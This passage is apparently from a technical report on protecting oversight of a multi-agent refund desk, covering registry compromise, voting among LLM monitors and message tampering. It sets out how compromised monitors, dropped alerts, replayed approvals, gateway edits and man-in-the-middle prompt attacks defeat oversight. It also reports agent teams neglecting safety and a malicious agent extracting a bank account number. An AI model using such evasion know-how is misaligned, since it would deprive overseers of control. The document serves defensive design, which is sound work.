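SAGA's signatures still limit what a dishonest registry can do. It can't redirect the deciding agent to a false paying agent, because it can't produce the owner's signature for a different address. It can't invent one-time keys for the same reason, though it can hand out too many or give them to the wrong agent. It also can't decrypt the agents' conversations, because it doesn't have the private keys. Moltbook's database, by contrast, contained everything an attacker needed to act as any agent.

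This protection depends on the certificate authority, the service that certifies each public key. SAGA's design keeps the authority independent of the registry, but the prototype runs it as part of the registry. An attacker who took over both could certify false keys, so a company using SAGA should run them separately.

### Copies that crash and copies that lie

Operators commonly protect a database by keeping several copies on different machines. SAGA can do this with Raft, which Ongaro and Ousterhout (2014) introduced in *In Search of an Understandable Consensus Algorithm*. The copies elect a leader, which receives every change and sends it to the others. A change counts once a majority has stored it. With 2f + 1 copies, the system survives the failure of any f, since the remaining f + 1 are still a majority. For example, three copies can survive one crash, and five can survive two.

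Raft is designed for copies that fail by stopping, but a compromised leader keeps running and sends the others whatever the attacker wants. If it leaves out the revocation of the deciding agent, all three copies will still list the agent as active. An attacker may not need to compromise the leader first. According to the documentation of TiKV, a database that uses Raft, any copy can misreport what it has stored to win the election for leader.

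This kind of replication can therefore make a compromise more likely. If an attacker has a 5 per cent chance of taking over each machine in a year, and the chances are independent, the chance of taking over at least one of three is about 14 per cent.

Majority voting among the three copies of the registry can fail when one of them is compromised. Suppose copies A and B are honest, C is compromised, and a slow network keeps messages between A and B from getting through. A votes to revoke an agent, and B votes to keep it active. C sends each of them a vote that matches its own. A and B each count two votes out of three and reach opposite decisions.

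Castro and Liskov (1999), in *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, explain how many copies it takes to avoid this. Suppose that up to f of n copies may be faulty. The faulty ones may never answer, so the system has to be able to proceed with n − f answers. But the f missing copies may be honest and merely slow, in which case f of the answers received are from liars. The honest answers must still outnumber the false ones:

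(n − f) − f > f, so n > 3f

The minimum is therefore 3f + 1 copies, or four to tolerate one liar.

In Castro and Liskov's method with four copies, one copy, the primary, gives each request a number and sends it to the others. The copies then exchange messages showing which request they received under that number, and they continue only if three of the four, including the primary, match. In a second round, each copy reports that it has seen this match, and three must do so before the request goes ahead. Each copy then carries out the request and sends its result to the client. The client accepts a result when two copies return the same one, since at most one of them can be returning a false result. If the primary stalls or sends conflicting requests, the other copies replace it.

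Any two groups of three out of four share at least two members. At most one of those two is compromised, and the other will not confirm two different requests under the same number, so C can no longer lead A and B to opposite decisions.

The method requires every honest copy to give the same answer to the same request. A registry looking up a policy can meet this requirement, but honest monitors may disagree about whether a message is harmful.

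Delays can stop progress for a while in Castro and Liskov's method, but they can't cause a wrong decision. Some earlier systems excluded any copy that answered too slowly, so an attacker could get honest copies excluded by slowing them down, which is usually easier than taking over a machine.

The guarantee holds only if no more than f copies are compromised, which is plausible only if the copies fail independently. Castro and Liskov recommend giving each copy a different operating system, implementation, root password and administrator. If each of four machines has an independent 5 per cent chance of compromise, the chance of losing two or more is about 1.4 per cent. If all four share a password, an attacker who steals it can compromise them all, so they are no safer than a single machine. Different implementations help less than one might hope, because programmers tend to make the same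 mistakes in the same difficult places, according to *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (2020), a blog review of Castro and Liskov's paper.

### What Byzantine replication costs

The first remedy Laws and colleagues propose, SAGA-BFT (for Byzantine fault tolerance), replicates the database and the components that handle requests and decide on access. It acts only when enough copies agree. If no more than f copies of each component are compromised, it prevents all the integrity and availability attacks they list.

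It handled about 1 per cent as many of the most common requests as SAGA with ordinary replication, partly because of the number of messages it needs. In Raft, the leader exchanges messages with each of the other copies, so the number of messages grows in proportion to the number of copies, n. In Byzantine agreement, every copy sends messages to every other, so the number grows roughly with n². Going from three copies to seven about doubles the traffic in Raft, while going from four to ten multiplies it by about six in Byzantine agreement.

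The figure of 1 per cent may overstate how much Byzantine agreement slows a system in general. Laws and colleagues compared two different database products, RethinkDB for ordinary replication and BigchainDB for the Byzantine version, so some of the gap may come from other differences between the products. Castro and Liskov built a Byzantine file service that was only 3 per cent slower than the standard unreplicated one. A file service does different work, so the two results aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that a purpose-built registry could do much better. However, the performance tests replicated only the database. A complete version would also have to replicate the rest of the registry, which is custom software and harder to get right. Mistakes in such protocols have caused security holes.

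The loss matters more for a large registry than for a small one. The SAGA presentation reports 100,000 to 200,000 requests a minute for key operations. One per cent of that would be at least 1,000 a minute, which is far too few for a service with millions of agents but ample for the refund desk. For a small company, the greater expense would be running four machines with different software and administrators.

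### Comparing two records of the same request

The second remedy, SAGA-MON, keeps the registry's ordinary replication and checks the registry's work afterwards. A separate program, the verifier, compares the database's actual contents with a record of every request to the registry and every reply, captured before the registry's own software can alter them. In a full deployment, the verifier would read the database directly from the machines' disks and require a majority of the copies to agree, so that a single falsified copy couldn't change the result.

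Each request has an identifier, which lets the verifier match it to a change in the database. It looks for several kinds of mismatch:

- If the registry reported success but no change follows within a set time, it dropped the request.
- If a change has no matching request, somebody inserted it.
- If the request and the change differ, somebody altered the request. A contact request, for example, must use up exactly one one-time key.
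- If the registry allowed or refused contact against the policy then in force, its decision was false. The verifier keeps its own reconstruction of the database so that it can work out the right answer.

Suppose the refunds manager revokes the deciding agent and the registry confirms the change. The verifier finds no such change in the database and raises an alarm a fraction of a second later. If it also has a third record, of the traffic between the registry's software and its database, it can identify which of the two is at fault, so the operator can rebuild only that part.

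In the experiment, the verifier waited 100 milliseconds for each change and detected every attack after a brief delay. But all the attacks came from the part of the registry that handles requests, and the verifier read the database through ordinary queries, for which a compromised database could have returned false results. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the verifier can detect a compromised request handler, but much weaker evidence that it can detect a compromised database.

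If the waiting time is too short, honest changes that arrive late look like dropped requests. Laws and colleagues chose 100 milliseconds because it practically eliminates false alarms between the east and west coasts of the United States. A large registry needs an extremely low false-alarm rate. If only one honest change in 100,000 arrived late, a registry with 100,000 requests a minute would produce one false alarm every minute. An attacker who could slow the network slightly might cause many more, and if each alarm triggered a rebuild, the registry would hardly ever be running. The operator could guard against this by checking the database a second time before rebuilding.

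Comparing requests with database entries won't catch a registry that admits a user without checking with the identity service, because the request and the new entry still match. The verifier would also need a record of the registry's traffic with the identity service.

### Testing the registry with known answers

The third remedy, SAGA-AUD, needs only an ordinary user's access, whereas the verifier needs access to the registry's machines. Agents' owners can therefore use SAGA-AUD without the operator's help. An auditor sends the registry requests whose correct answers are known and checks the replies. Each cycle has four tests. The auditor tries to register a user with invalid credentials, which the registry should refuse. It registers an agent, revokes it and checks that nobody can reach it. For the other two tests, it registers one pair of agents whose policies forbid contact and another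 pair whose policies allow it, and checks that the registry blocks contact between the first pair and allows it between the second.

The time this takes to expose a dishonest registry follows from four quantities. Let α be the probability that the registry attacks any given request, q the probability that a test notices an attack on it, m the number of tests in a cycle and δ the time from one cycle to the next. One test exposes the registry with probability αq. If the tests are independent, all m miss with probability (1 − αq)^m, so a cycle succeeds with probability

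s = 1 − (1 − αq)^m

On average, it takes 1/s cycles to get the first success. The expected time to detection is therefore

δ / (1 − (1 − αq)^m)

The table uses Laws and colleagues' settings of δ = 15 seconds and q = 1. They ran four tests per cycle, but only three were effective because the experiment did not include an attack on identity checks. The last column gives the corresponding times.

| Share of requests attacked | Four effective tests | Three effective tests |
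|---|---|---|
| 30% | 20 seconds | 23 seconds |
| 10% | 44 seconds | 55 seconds |
| 1% | 6.3 minutes | 8.4 minutes |
| 0.1% | 63 minutes | 83 minutes |

In the experiment, the registry attacked 30 per cent of requests. The formula for three effective tests predicts 3.6 detections a minute, and the observed rate was close to that.

A compromised registry has to attack rarely to stay hidden. If the auditor runs 16 tests a minute, the registry can attack no more than about one request in 150 to have a 90 per cent chance of going undetected for a minute. But to be 99 per cent sure of catching, within a minute, a registry that attacks 1 per cent of requests, the auditor would need to run about 460 tests in that minute.

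If the registry attacks at random, attacking less often delays detection but barely changes how many genuine requests it corrupts first. On average, that number is roughly the number of genuine requests per test, whatever the value of α. In the performance measurements, tests made up a quarter of all traffic, or one for every three genuine requests, so the registry would corrupt about three before the auditor caught it. With only 16 tests a minute among 100,000 genuine requests, it would corrupt more than 6,000.

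This reasoning fails if the attacks aren't random. Laws and colleagues had their dishonest registry attack users indiscriminately, and they assume that it can't tell an auditor from anyone else. To make this assumption realistic, they recommend that auditors use the same software as other users, connect from similar networks, vary their timing and mix with a larger group. But an attacker who wants to keep one compromised agent active at the refund desk only has to block that agent's revocation, which doesn't require recognising auditors. Every test by an outside auditor would pass, because α is zero for everyone except the victim.

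The refund desk could still catch this attack by revoking the agent and then having another agent ask the registry for access to the revoked one. The verifier would also catch the attack, because it examines every request instead of a sample. Auditing is therefore most useful to owners who can't see the registry's records and who test the particular rules they depend on.

### Stronger protection for the most sensitive agents

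The fourth remedy, SAGA-HYB, divides the registry into partitions, each responsible for some of the users and agents. Agents with access to sensitive data or money go on a partition with Byzantine replication. Agents that could do little harm can use partitions with ordinary replication, and the rest go on partitions with log monitoring. A router sends each request to the right partition. With ten equal partitions, an attacker who compromises the software or database of one can affect only about a tenth of the records.

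The next table compares the four remedies. Each delay is for one exchange between an agent in Europe and a registry in the United States.

| Version | Who runs the defence | Effect on integrity and availability attacks | Throughput | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAGA with ordinary replication | Nobody | None | 100% | 0.32 s |
| Byzantine replication | Registry operator | Prevents them | About 1% | 2.45 s |
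| Log monitoring | Cloud or system operator | Detects them, usually within a second | About 95% | 0.33–0.34 s |
| Auditing | Agents' owners | Detects some, in seconds to hours | About 85% | 0.33–0.34 s |
| Hybrid, one Byzantine partition in ten | Registry and cloud operators | Prevents some, detects others | Depends on the mix | 0.63 s on average |

The hybrid's delay is the time taken to go through the router plus the average delay over the partitions. An average of 0.63 seconds is a little misleading, because no agent has that delay. Agents on the Byzantine partition still wait about 2.5 seconds, and most others wait about 0.4 seconds.

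Even the longest delay is short compared with the time the language models take. Laws and colleagues had pairs of agents schedule a meeting, file an expense report and write a blog post. The models' processing took 8.3, 18.6 and 34.3 seconds, respectively. Byzantine replication lengthened the whole task by 23 per cent for the meeting, 11 per cent for the expense report and 6 per cent for the blog post. This delay occurs only when an agent needs a new token. The loss of throughput is a much more serious obstacle, because requests will queue if the registry can't keep up.

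At the refund desk, the deciding and paying agents belong on the Byzantine partition, since a false answer about either could cost money directly. The agents that read emails aren't permitted to make payments, so they could go on a monitored partition, even though attackers are more likely to compromise them. The router is a new point of attack because an attacker who controls it can drop a revocation before it reaches any partition. The sender should therefore wait for a confirmation signed by the partition itself.

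### Decentralised and public registries

Some designs avoid a single central registry. *Evolution of AI Agent Registry Solutions* (Singh, Ehtesham and colleagues, 2025) compares five approaches, including a central directory, a company-wide one, and a system in which agents publish descriptions of themselves. Another, the AGNTCY directory, spreads its records over many machines. This removes the single target but doesn't by itself prevent false information. Laws and colleagues point out that AGNTCY's design doesn't account for compromised machines among its members.

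A more basic weakness of self-published descriptions is that nobody vouches for them. According to the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), storing them on a blockchain makes them permanent and public but doesn't make them accurate. Byzantine agreement can ensure that every copy of the blockchain contains the same description of an agent, even if that description is false.

Public records can help outsiders hold the registry to its earlier statements. In *A Scalable Trust Discovery Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (2026), the registry adds evidence of each registration to a public transparency log, which outsiders can use to confirm an agent's owner, version, public key and status without relying on the registry alone. The refunds manager could look for the revocation in the log and complain if it wasn't there. But a log of registrations doesn't show which agents the registry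 has allowed to contact which others, so it wouldn't reveal a one-time key given to the wrong agent.

### Harm that remains after detection

None of the four remedies prevents the theft of private data. Byzantine agreement ensures that the copies give correct answers, but a compromised copy can answer every request correctly and still pass the data to an attacker, as Castro and Liskov acknowledged in 1999. Keeping four complete copies instead of one also gives an attacker more places to steal the data from. Log monitoring adds another, because the verifier sees users' requests unencrypted. Auditors can't detect a leak, because the registry's replies remain correct.

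The best protection is to give the registry fewer secrets. SAGA stores users' passwords only in scrambled form, but the registry still receives the actual password at registration and at every login, and one of the two confidentiality attacks captured it during registration. Users already have signing keys, so they could log in by signing a fresh challenge instead, which would leave no password for a thief to try elsewhere. Splitting secrets between copies of the registry, so that no single copy can read them, works for data that the registry only stores, but it doesn't work easily for contact policies, which the registry must read to enforce.

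Monitoring and auditing also leave a period before detection in which attacks succeed. Once either raises an alarm, the operator can rebuild the compromised part from a trusted copy of the software while owners pause their agents. This restores correct behaviour but doesn't undo the earlier attacks. In one of Laws and colleagues' demonstrations, a malicious agent got another agent to reveal its owner's bank account number in the victim's first reply, so even a few seconds of forbidden contact can be enough to cause harm.

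The registry's records may need repair as well. If the registry skipped identity checks, the operator has to verify all users again or compare the whole list with the identity service's records. A corrupted registration can lock its victim out permanently, because SAGA allows each person only one account and the damaged entry counts as that account. The operator needs a way to correct individual entries by hand. Each correction needs a second person's approval, because an attacker could use the same procedure to take over somebody's account.

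## Does voting among several monitors protect against a compromised one?

Voting can override a compromised copy of a registry because the uncompromised copies all hold the same record. Monitors vote on whether a message is harmful, and even uncompromised monitors can misjudge that. If one of three monitors passes a message that the other two flag, that monitor may be compromised, mistaken or the only one that is right.

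He and Yu (2026), in *The Honest Quorum Problem*, describe monitors that prove their identity, follow the voting rules, sign correctly and still approve a harmful action together. Suppose N monitors vote and an action needs q approvals. An attacker controls up to f monitors. Up to e honest ones may wrongly approve the same harmful action, and up to u honest ones may fail to approve a harmless one. If a trusted coordinator counts the votes, harmful actions can't pass when

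q > f + e

and harmless actions still can when

q ≤ N − f − u

With three monitors and a quorum of two, the refund desk can tolerate one compromised monitor only if neither honest monitor makes a mistake. To tolerate one compromised monitor and one mistake of either kind, it would need five monitors and a quorum of three. Both e and u are estimates from tests. He and Yu attach a probability to each because all the honest monitors could be wrong at once.

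### Counting the votes

Ordinary software should count the votes, because language models are bad at reaching agreement by discussion. In *Can AI Agents Agree?* (2026), groups of agents running small Qwen3 models tried to agree on a number, with no reason to prefer one over another, and a single Byzantine agent was enough to make agreement collapse. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (2026) reports failures even when hostile agents made up less than a third of the group, a proportion at which agreement is possible according to classical theory. Wrapping the agents in classical filtering software restored agreement when every agent could communicate with every other.

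The counting rule can also be a weakness. Xu, Ounis and colleagues (2026), in *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents*, found a flaw in their own voting protocol. Suppose eight honest agents split five to three in favour of "insufficient evidence", and two compromised agents vote "supported". The vote is then tied, and the published tie-break rule chose "supported", so the two compromised agents got the losing answer certified. Xu and colleagues now require a winning margin of at least one vote.

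They also tried to identify compromised voters by their reasoning. This failed with free text because honest agents' explanations varied too much for the attackers' to stand out. A stricter output format cut the variation among honest agents to about a twentieth. Monitors should therefore report their verdicts in fixed fields, even if they add an explanation for human reviewers.

### Three monitors, one of them compromised

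Suppose each of the refund desk's monitors misses 16 per cent of attacks and wrongly flags 11 per cent of harmless messages, about the rates that Gemma 4 had in the Sentinel test. If their errors are independent and two flags are needed to block a message, an attack gets through when at least two monitors miss it:

3 × 0.16² × 0.84 + 0.16³ = 6.9 per cent

If an attacker controls one monitor and stops it from flagging anything, both honest monitors have to catch the attack. The miss rate rises to 1 − 0.84², or 29.4 per cent, which is worse than relying on one honest monitor. Each cell in the table gives the share of attacks missed, followed by the share of harmless messages blocked.

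| Flags needed to block | All three honest | One never flags | One always flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.4% / 29.5% | 2.6% / 20.8% | 0% / 100% |
| Two | 6.9% / 3.4% | 29.4% / 1.2% | 2.6% / 20.8% |
| Three | 40.7% / 0.1% | 100% / 0% | 29.4% / 1.2% |

Blocking on any single flag is the best protection against a silent monitor, but it lets one compromised monitor stop all the work. Even when no monitor is compromised, this rule would produce about 106 false alarms from 360 harmless messages an hour, far more than the 24 cases the desk's reviewers can examine. Requiring two flags would reduce the false alarms to about 12.

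The desk could block payment orders on any single flag and keep the quorum of two for other messages. It handles only about 20 payment orders an hour, so this would hold up about six honest ones, which the reviewers could check. Adding a fourth monitor while keeping the quorum at two would also help, since the miss rate with one silent monitor would fall back to 6.9 per cent. But a fourth monitor would give an attacker one more target, and a compromised monitor that always flagged would push false alarms to 29.5 per cent.

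All these figures assume that the monitors' errors are independent. If the three honest monitors always make the same mistakes, they miss 16 per cent of attacks and wrongly flag 11 per cent of harmless messages under every rule in the table, so voting is no better than using one of them alone.

### How often models make the same mistakes

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, the rate was 60 per cent, compared with 33 per cent expected from random choice. Among 349 models on another, it was 42 per cent, compared with 13 per cent by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

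Shared errors can make a vote less accurate than its best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. For 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but the majority vote could not identify which one.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much independent information a panel contains. Nine models from seven companies judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli used 1,000 pairs of sentences, each labelled by 100 people, and treated the majority label as correct. The number of effective votes is

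k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors, from 0 for independent errors to 1 for identical ones. The measured φ was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent votes. With that correlation, no number of judges would be worth more than 2.6.

The panel was right 72.0 per cent of the time, compared with 71.8 per cent for its best member. Kohli estimates that independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94 per cent. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong in 9.1 per cent of cases. Ambiguous sentences explain only part of this, because the panel was equivalent to only 2.7 independent votes even on the pairs that people found easy.

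Kohli's correlation gives a rough idea of the effect on the refund desk, though it comes from judging sentences, not detecting attacks. Suppose there is a 39 per cent chance that all three monitors succeed or fail together on a message, and that otherwise their errors are independent. A quorum of two then misses 10.4 per cent of attacks instead of 6.9. Blocking on any flag is affected much more, missing 6.5 per cent instead of 0.4, because it relies on at least one monitor catching what the others miss.

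A monitor that resembles the worker it checks is also a problem. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025), nine models judged other models' answers. The judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the analysis controlled for accuracy. One Qwen judge accepted 71 per cent of a smaller Qwen model's answers but 67 per cent of those from a more accurate Llama model. If the refund desk's deciding agent and its monitors run on similar models, the monitors may approve the agent's mistakes.

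### False consensus

Reid and colleagues use the term "false consensus" for agents that agree on a wrong conclusion and reinforce it. This can happen because the agents share a model, training or prompts and so make the same errors from the start. As evidence, Reid and colleagues cite the 60 per cent figure from Kim and colleagues, but they apply it to all of the more than 350 models instead of the 71 it describes. False consensus can also happen when agents see each other's answers and change their own to match. A compromised monitor could exploit this by voting early and sounding certain.

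Blind voting prevents monitors from influencing one another's first answers. Reid and colleagues also suggest varying the order in which agents contribute and limiting how much of the earlier discussion they see. In the travel prototype, the monitor's alerts also go to a live dashboard feed. A second monitor with access to that feed could read them before voting. An operator who adds monitors to such a system should send alerts only to the coordinator until every monitor has voted.

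Using models from different vendors is not enough to prevent false consensus. The AI Village agents that searched for the invented contact list came from several companies. Reid and colleagues conclude that mixing models can weaken such a cascade but does not reliably stop it.

### When everyone leaves safety to somebody else

A group can also fail because each member assumes a problem is another member's job. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, studied this diffusion of responsibility by comparing single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers. All the agents in a team ran the same Claude model, and none was hostile.

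In one task, teams and single agents had to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases while keeping the average cost below $1,000 per patient. Meeting both targets was impossible, so they had to choose between safety and cost. Srinivasan and colleagues ran each combination of model and team design about 30 times. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the team's program had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was 35 to 36 points with two other models and at most five with the remaining two. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points. A good result on one task is therefore weak evidence that a team will be safe on another.

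Agents in teams tested the complete program less often, and when they noticed harm they were less likely to fix it. The gap on the sepsis task averaged 24 points across the five models, but shrank to four when the analysis accounted for whether any agent had tested the program, found harm and tried to fix it. The link was much weaker in the news task, where these behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

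Naming one programmer as safety lead, with authority to change any file, raised the average score on the sepsis task by 26 points over the ordinary team. Adding a safety document written by the manager raised the gain to 32 points, and this combination was the most reliable across both programming tasks. Peer review did not reliably help, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems, and neither did a group chat or telling every programmer that it was personally responsible for safety.

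Srinivasan and colleagues tested teams that build things, not panels of monitors, but the same gap could open at the refund desk. Each monitor might judge single messages correctly while none checks whether the whole refund makes sense. The desk could make one monitor, a safety lead, responsible for that check. No agent in the experiment was compromised, so it didn't measure how much harm a hostile lead could do. The desk would be safer if the lead could stop a refund but not release one that other monitors have blocked.

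### Which differences between monitors help

The evidence is strongest for monitors that use different methods, although the benefit depends on how the operator combines them. In Gosmar and Dahl's separate test on 100 conversations, fixed text patterns caught 23 of the 50 hostile ones and the behavioural check caught 40. Together they caught all 50, because the patterns detected attackers who switched senders and the behavioural check detected bursts and repeated probing. The combination still produced all 25 of the behavioural check's false alarms.

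On the main set of 1,000 messages, adding both checks to Gemma 4 under an any-flag rule produced only extra false alarms. With the more cautious Qwen3, it raised attacks caught from 217 to 276 and false alarms from 11 to 58. A second method is useful only if it catches attacks that the first one misses, and a majority vote can discard even those extra detections. When Gosmar and Dahl required two of the three detectors to agree, attacks caught fell from 419 with Gemma 4 alone to 158, because the two simpler detectors outvoted Gemma 4.

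He and Yu (2026) report a much larger gain in *Semantic Quorum Assurance*. They used validators from different model families and gave them different roles, such as security auditor or database administrator. Some roles had a veto, and riskier actions needed stronger approval. On constructed scenarios, excluding ambiguous ones, the share of unsafe actions approved fell from 18.5 per cent with a single validator to 0.3 per cent. The typical delay was between 1.45 and 4.12 seconds. The test changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the gain came from diversity and how much from the vetoes. An attacker who controls a validator with a veto can block every action that needs its approval.

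A difference in vendor, by contrast, is a poor indicator that two monitors' errors are independent. In Kohli's panel, the average correlation was about 0.44 for pairs from the same company and 0.39 for pairs from different companies, and the three most similar pairs were all from different companies. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) tested an auditor that checked other models' findings on 300 claims. Using an auditor from another model family did not make the results more accurate or more independent of the original judge. A second vendor still offers some protection against compromise, because a back door in one company's model may not exist in another's.

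Changing only the prompt wording or the randomness of the output left Kohli's panel at about 2.2 effective votes, and asking the judges to reason step by step reduced it to 1.9. Pavlíček and colleagues had somewhat more success when they asked one model five times, with the evidence in a different order each time. The majority vote was right on 196 claims instead of 186. But five readings by the same model offer no protection if an attacker controls that model.

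None of these experiments isolates the effect of giving monitors different inputs, so the case for doing so rests mostly on reasoning. If one of the refund desk's monitors sees only the payment order and the order database, an injection in a customer's email can't reach it directly. That monitor also can't notice the injection, so it should be used alongside the monitors that read emails, not instead of them.

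An operator can measure how independent the monitors are by giving them all the same known attacks and counting how many they miss together. Suppose two monitors each miss 80 of 500 attacks. If their errors were independent, they would both miss about 13. If they both miss 60, the correlation between their errors is about 0.7, and the second monitor adds little, even if a different company made it.

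## How can messages and logs be altered in transit or in storage?

Even if all three of the refund desk's monitors judge a message correctly, the coordinator may receive something different from what they sent. An attacker on one of the desk's 21 links can interfere with its traffic without taking over any of the thirteen members. Most of the traffic is routine, but other components act directly on alerts, approvals, stop orders and status reports. The table shows what an attacker could gain from each.

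| Message | Reading it | Changing it | Dropping it | Delaying it | Replaying it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert from a monitor to the coordinator | Reveals which frauds the monitors catch | Blames an honest agent | Keeps a compromised agent at work | Gives that agent more time | Puts a cleared agent under suspicion again |
| Approval of a payment | Reveals customers' names and amounts | Turns a $24 refund into $240 | Leaves the customer waiting | Makes the payment provider time out | Makes the company pay twice |
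| Stop order from the coordinator to the registry | Warns the attacker of discovery | Cuts off the wrong agent | Leaves the compromised agent connected | Allows about one more payment a minute | Cuts off an agent the desk had cleared |
| Status report | Reveals when a monitor is down | Makes a failed monitor look healthy | Makes a healthy monitor look failed | Makes a healthy monitor look failed | Makes a failed monitor look healthy |

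If an attacker drops every alert on the link between one monitor and the coordinator, the share of attacks missed rises from 6.9 to 29.4 per cent, assuming a quorum of two and independent errors. Compromising the monitor would cause the same increase, but here the monitor still works properly and would pass any test the desk ran on it.

### An agent in the middle

*Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2025) measured how much an attacker can do by altering the messages sent to a single agent. In the paper's threat model, the attacker can't interfere with the agents, the other links, or any tools or databases. The attacker knows what task the team is working on, but not which models it uses or how its members are connected. A language model run by the attacker reads each intercepted message, judges how well its previous alteration worked and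 writes the next one accordingly.

The attacker tried either to make the team refuse its task (a denial of service) or to make it produce a particular wrong result, such as a shifted answer to a multiple-choice question or a program with unwanted code added. The teams had three to six agents, all running GPT-4o, and were built with the AutoGen and Camel frameworks. The table gives the range of success rates across both frameworks.

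| Attacker's aim | Agents in a chain | Other ways of connecting them |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer to a question | 77.4–93.1% | 40.7–72.6% |
| Unwanted code in a program | 95.2–98.5% | 73.1–96.3% |
| Refusal of the task | 84.5–99.3% | 63.8–97.1% |

Agents that discuss a question with each other can notice a strange answer and object to it. They have less reason to object to unwanted code, because it leaves the rest of the program working. In an AutoGen team where all the agents could talk to each other, the attack also succeeded far more often against the last agent to speak. It produced the chosen wrong answer to 95.3 per cent of biology questions when it targeted the third and last agent, compared with 43.9 per cent when it targeted the second. If the same holds for oversight, the approvals at the end of a process need the most protection.

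He, Lin and colleagues also attacked two ready-made software-development teams. The attack succeeded 75.7 to 100 per cent of the time in MetaGPT, which passes work down a chain without checking it. In ChatDev, it never worked through the agents playing the chief executive and the chief product officer, but it succeeded 45.4 to 69.3 per cent of the time through the two agents involved in writing code. The researchers attribute the attack's failure through the two executives to ChatDev's fixed goal and output for each phase. This is a reason to give oversight messages fixed fields too. A stop order with room only for an agent's name and a reason code leaves little space for an injected instruction, although an attacker could still change the name.

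The attack also works on a newer model than GPT-4o. Lun, Kolte and colleagues (2026), in *MIRROR*, repeated it on teams of agents running Google's Gemma 4 with 31 billion parameters. It succeeded on every programming task in AutoGen and on 16.4 to 59.1 per cent of them in Camel, depending on how the agents were connected. On multiple-choice questions, connecting the agents in a chain gave the attack its lowest success rate in AutoGen (20.1 per cent) but its highest in Camel (89.8 per cent), so rearranging the agents is not a dependable defence. Lun and colleagues had to rebuild the attack from its published description, which may explain some of the differences from the original results.

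### Where encryption ends

The usual protection for a link is TLS (Transport Layer Security), the encryption used by HTTPS websites. The receiving machine proves its identity with a certificate, and the two machines agree on secret keys. Every piece of traffic carries a check value that depends on those keys and on its place in the sequence. An attacker between the machines therefore can't read the traffic, change it unnoticed or slip an old piece back into the connection.

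That person can still delay the traffic or cut it off, and can see when data flows and how much. If a monitor always contacts the coordinator a few seconds after a suspicious message, an observer can guess that the monitor has sent an alert, even without reading it.

TLS protects a message only as far as the machine that decrypts it, and that machine may not be the final recipient. Companies often send agents' messages through a gateway or message broker, sometimes one that another company runs. The gateway decrypts each message to route it, log it or apply limits, then encrypts it again for the next connection. Anyone who controls the gateway can change the text while it is decrypted. Both TLS connections are valid, so neither the sender nor the recipient sees anything wrong.

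An oversight system can't simply remove such points, because its monitors have to read the messages. If the deciding agent encrypted its payment orders so that only the paying agent could read them, a dishonest gateway couldn't read or alter them, but the monitors couldn't inspect them either. The desk mainly needs to know that nobody has changed an order, and it can check this without keeping the order secret.

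### Signatures, sequence numbers and keys

A digital signature lets the recipient detect changes to a message. The deciding agent computes a hash (a short fingerprint) of its message and signs the hash with a private key. The paying agent checks the signature with the matching public key. A monitor or gateway along the way can read the message, but any change makes the signature check fail. A gateway that has a good reason to edit messages, such as removing card numbers, has to sign the edited version itself, and the recipient has to decide whether to accept that gateway's edits.

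The sender and recipient must compute the digest from identical bytes. Software can write the same data with its fields in a different order or with extra spaces, and either difference would make a message that nobody tampered with fail the check. The sender and recipient therefore need a canonical form, which is one agreed way of writing each message.

An attacker can resend a signed approval, and its signature will still be valid. The signed text therefore needs a sequence number. Once the paying agent has accepted message 41 from the deciding agent, it refuses any message numbered 41 or below. It must keep that number through a restart, or an attacker could crash it and then replay old approvals. The signature should also cover the recipient and the specific refund, so that nobody can reuse the approval for a different one.

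Sequence numbers also reveal dropped messages, but only when the next message arrives. If an attacker drops a monitor's alert number 17, the coordinator may not notice until number 18 arrives, which could be hours later. The monitor can shorten this delay by including the number of its latest alert in each signed heartbeat. With a heartbeat every ten seconds, the coordinator would learn of the missing alert within about ten seconds. An attacker who also blocked the heartbeats would trigger the timeout for a failed monitor.

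Signatures and numbers do not prevent an attacker from delaying a message. The deciding agent can set each approval to expire after a fixed time, such as 60 seconds, and the paying agent then refuses expired approvals. Stop orders should not expire, because the registry should carry them out even if they arrive late. To prevent an old stop order from undoing a later release, the registry should follow the coordinator's highest-numbered order about each agent.

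All this depends on the keys. The refund desk would need thirteen key pairs, one for each member, and a trustworthy way to distribute the public keys. A registry can do this if an independent authority certifies the keys. The private keys should be out of the language models' reach, because an agent can leak anything in its context. A small separate program can hold an agent's private key and sign on its behalf. When the desk replaces a key, it has to keep the old public key to check old records.

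This is manageable for thirteen members with one owner. It is much harder when many companies run their own agents and each has to issue, store and replace keys that all the others accept. Signatures also don't show whether a compromised sender's messages are false.

### What the current protocols require

A2A (Agent2Agent) is an open standard that lets agents from different vendors exchange tasks. Version 1.0 was released on 12 March 2026, according to the reference page *A2A Protocol*. *Enterprise Implementation of A2A* says that all A2A traffic in production must use HTTPS and that clients should verify the server's identity. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* also lists mutual TLS, in which the client presents a certificate too, as one of several options.

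An A2A client identifies itself with credentials in the HTTP header of each request, outside the message (Red Hat, 2025). A gateway that decrypts the request can therefore alter the message and pass it on with the sender's genuine credentials attached.

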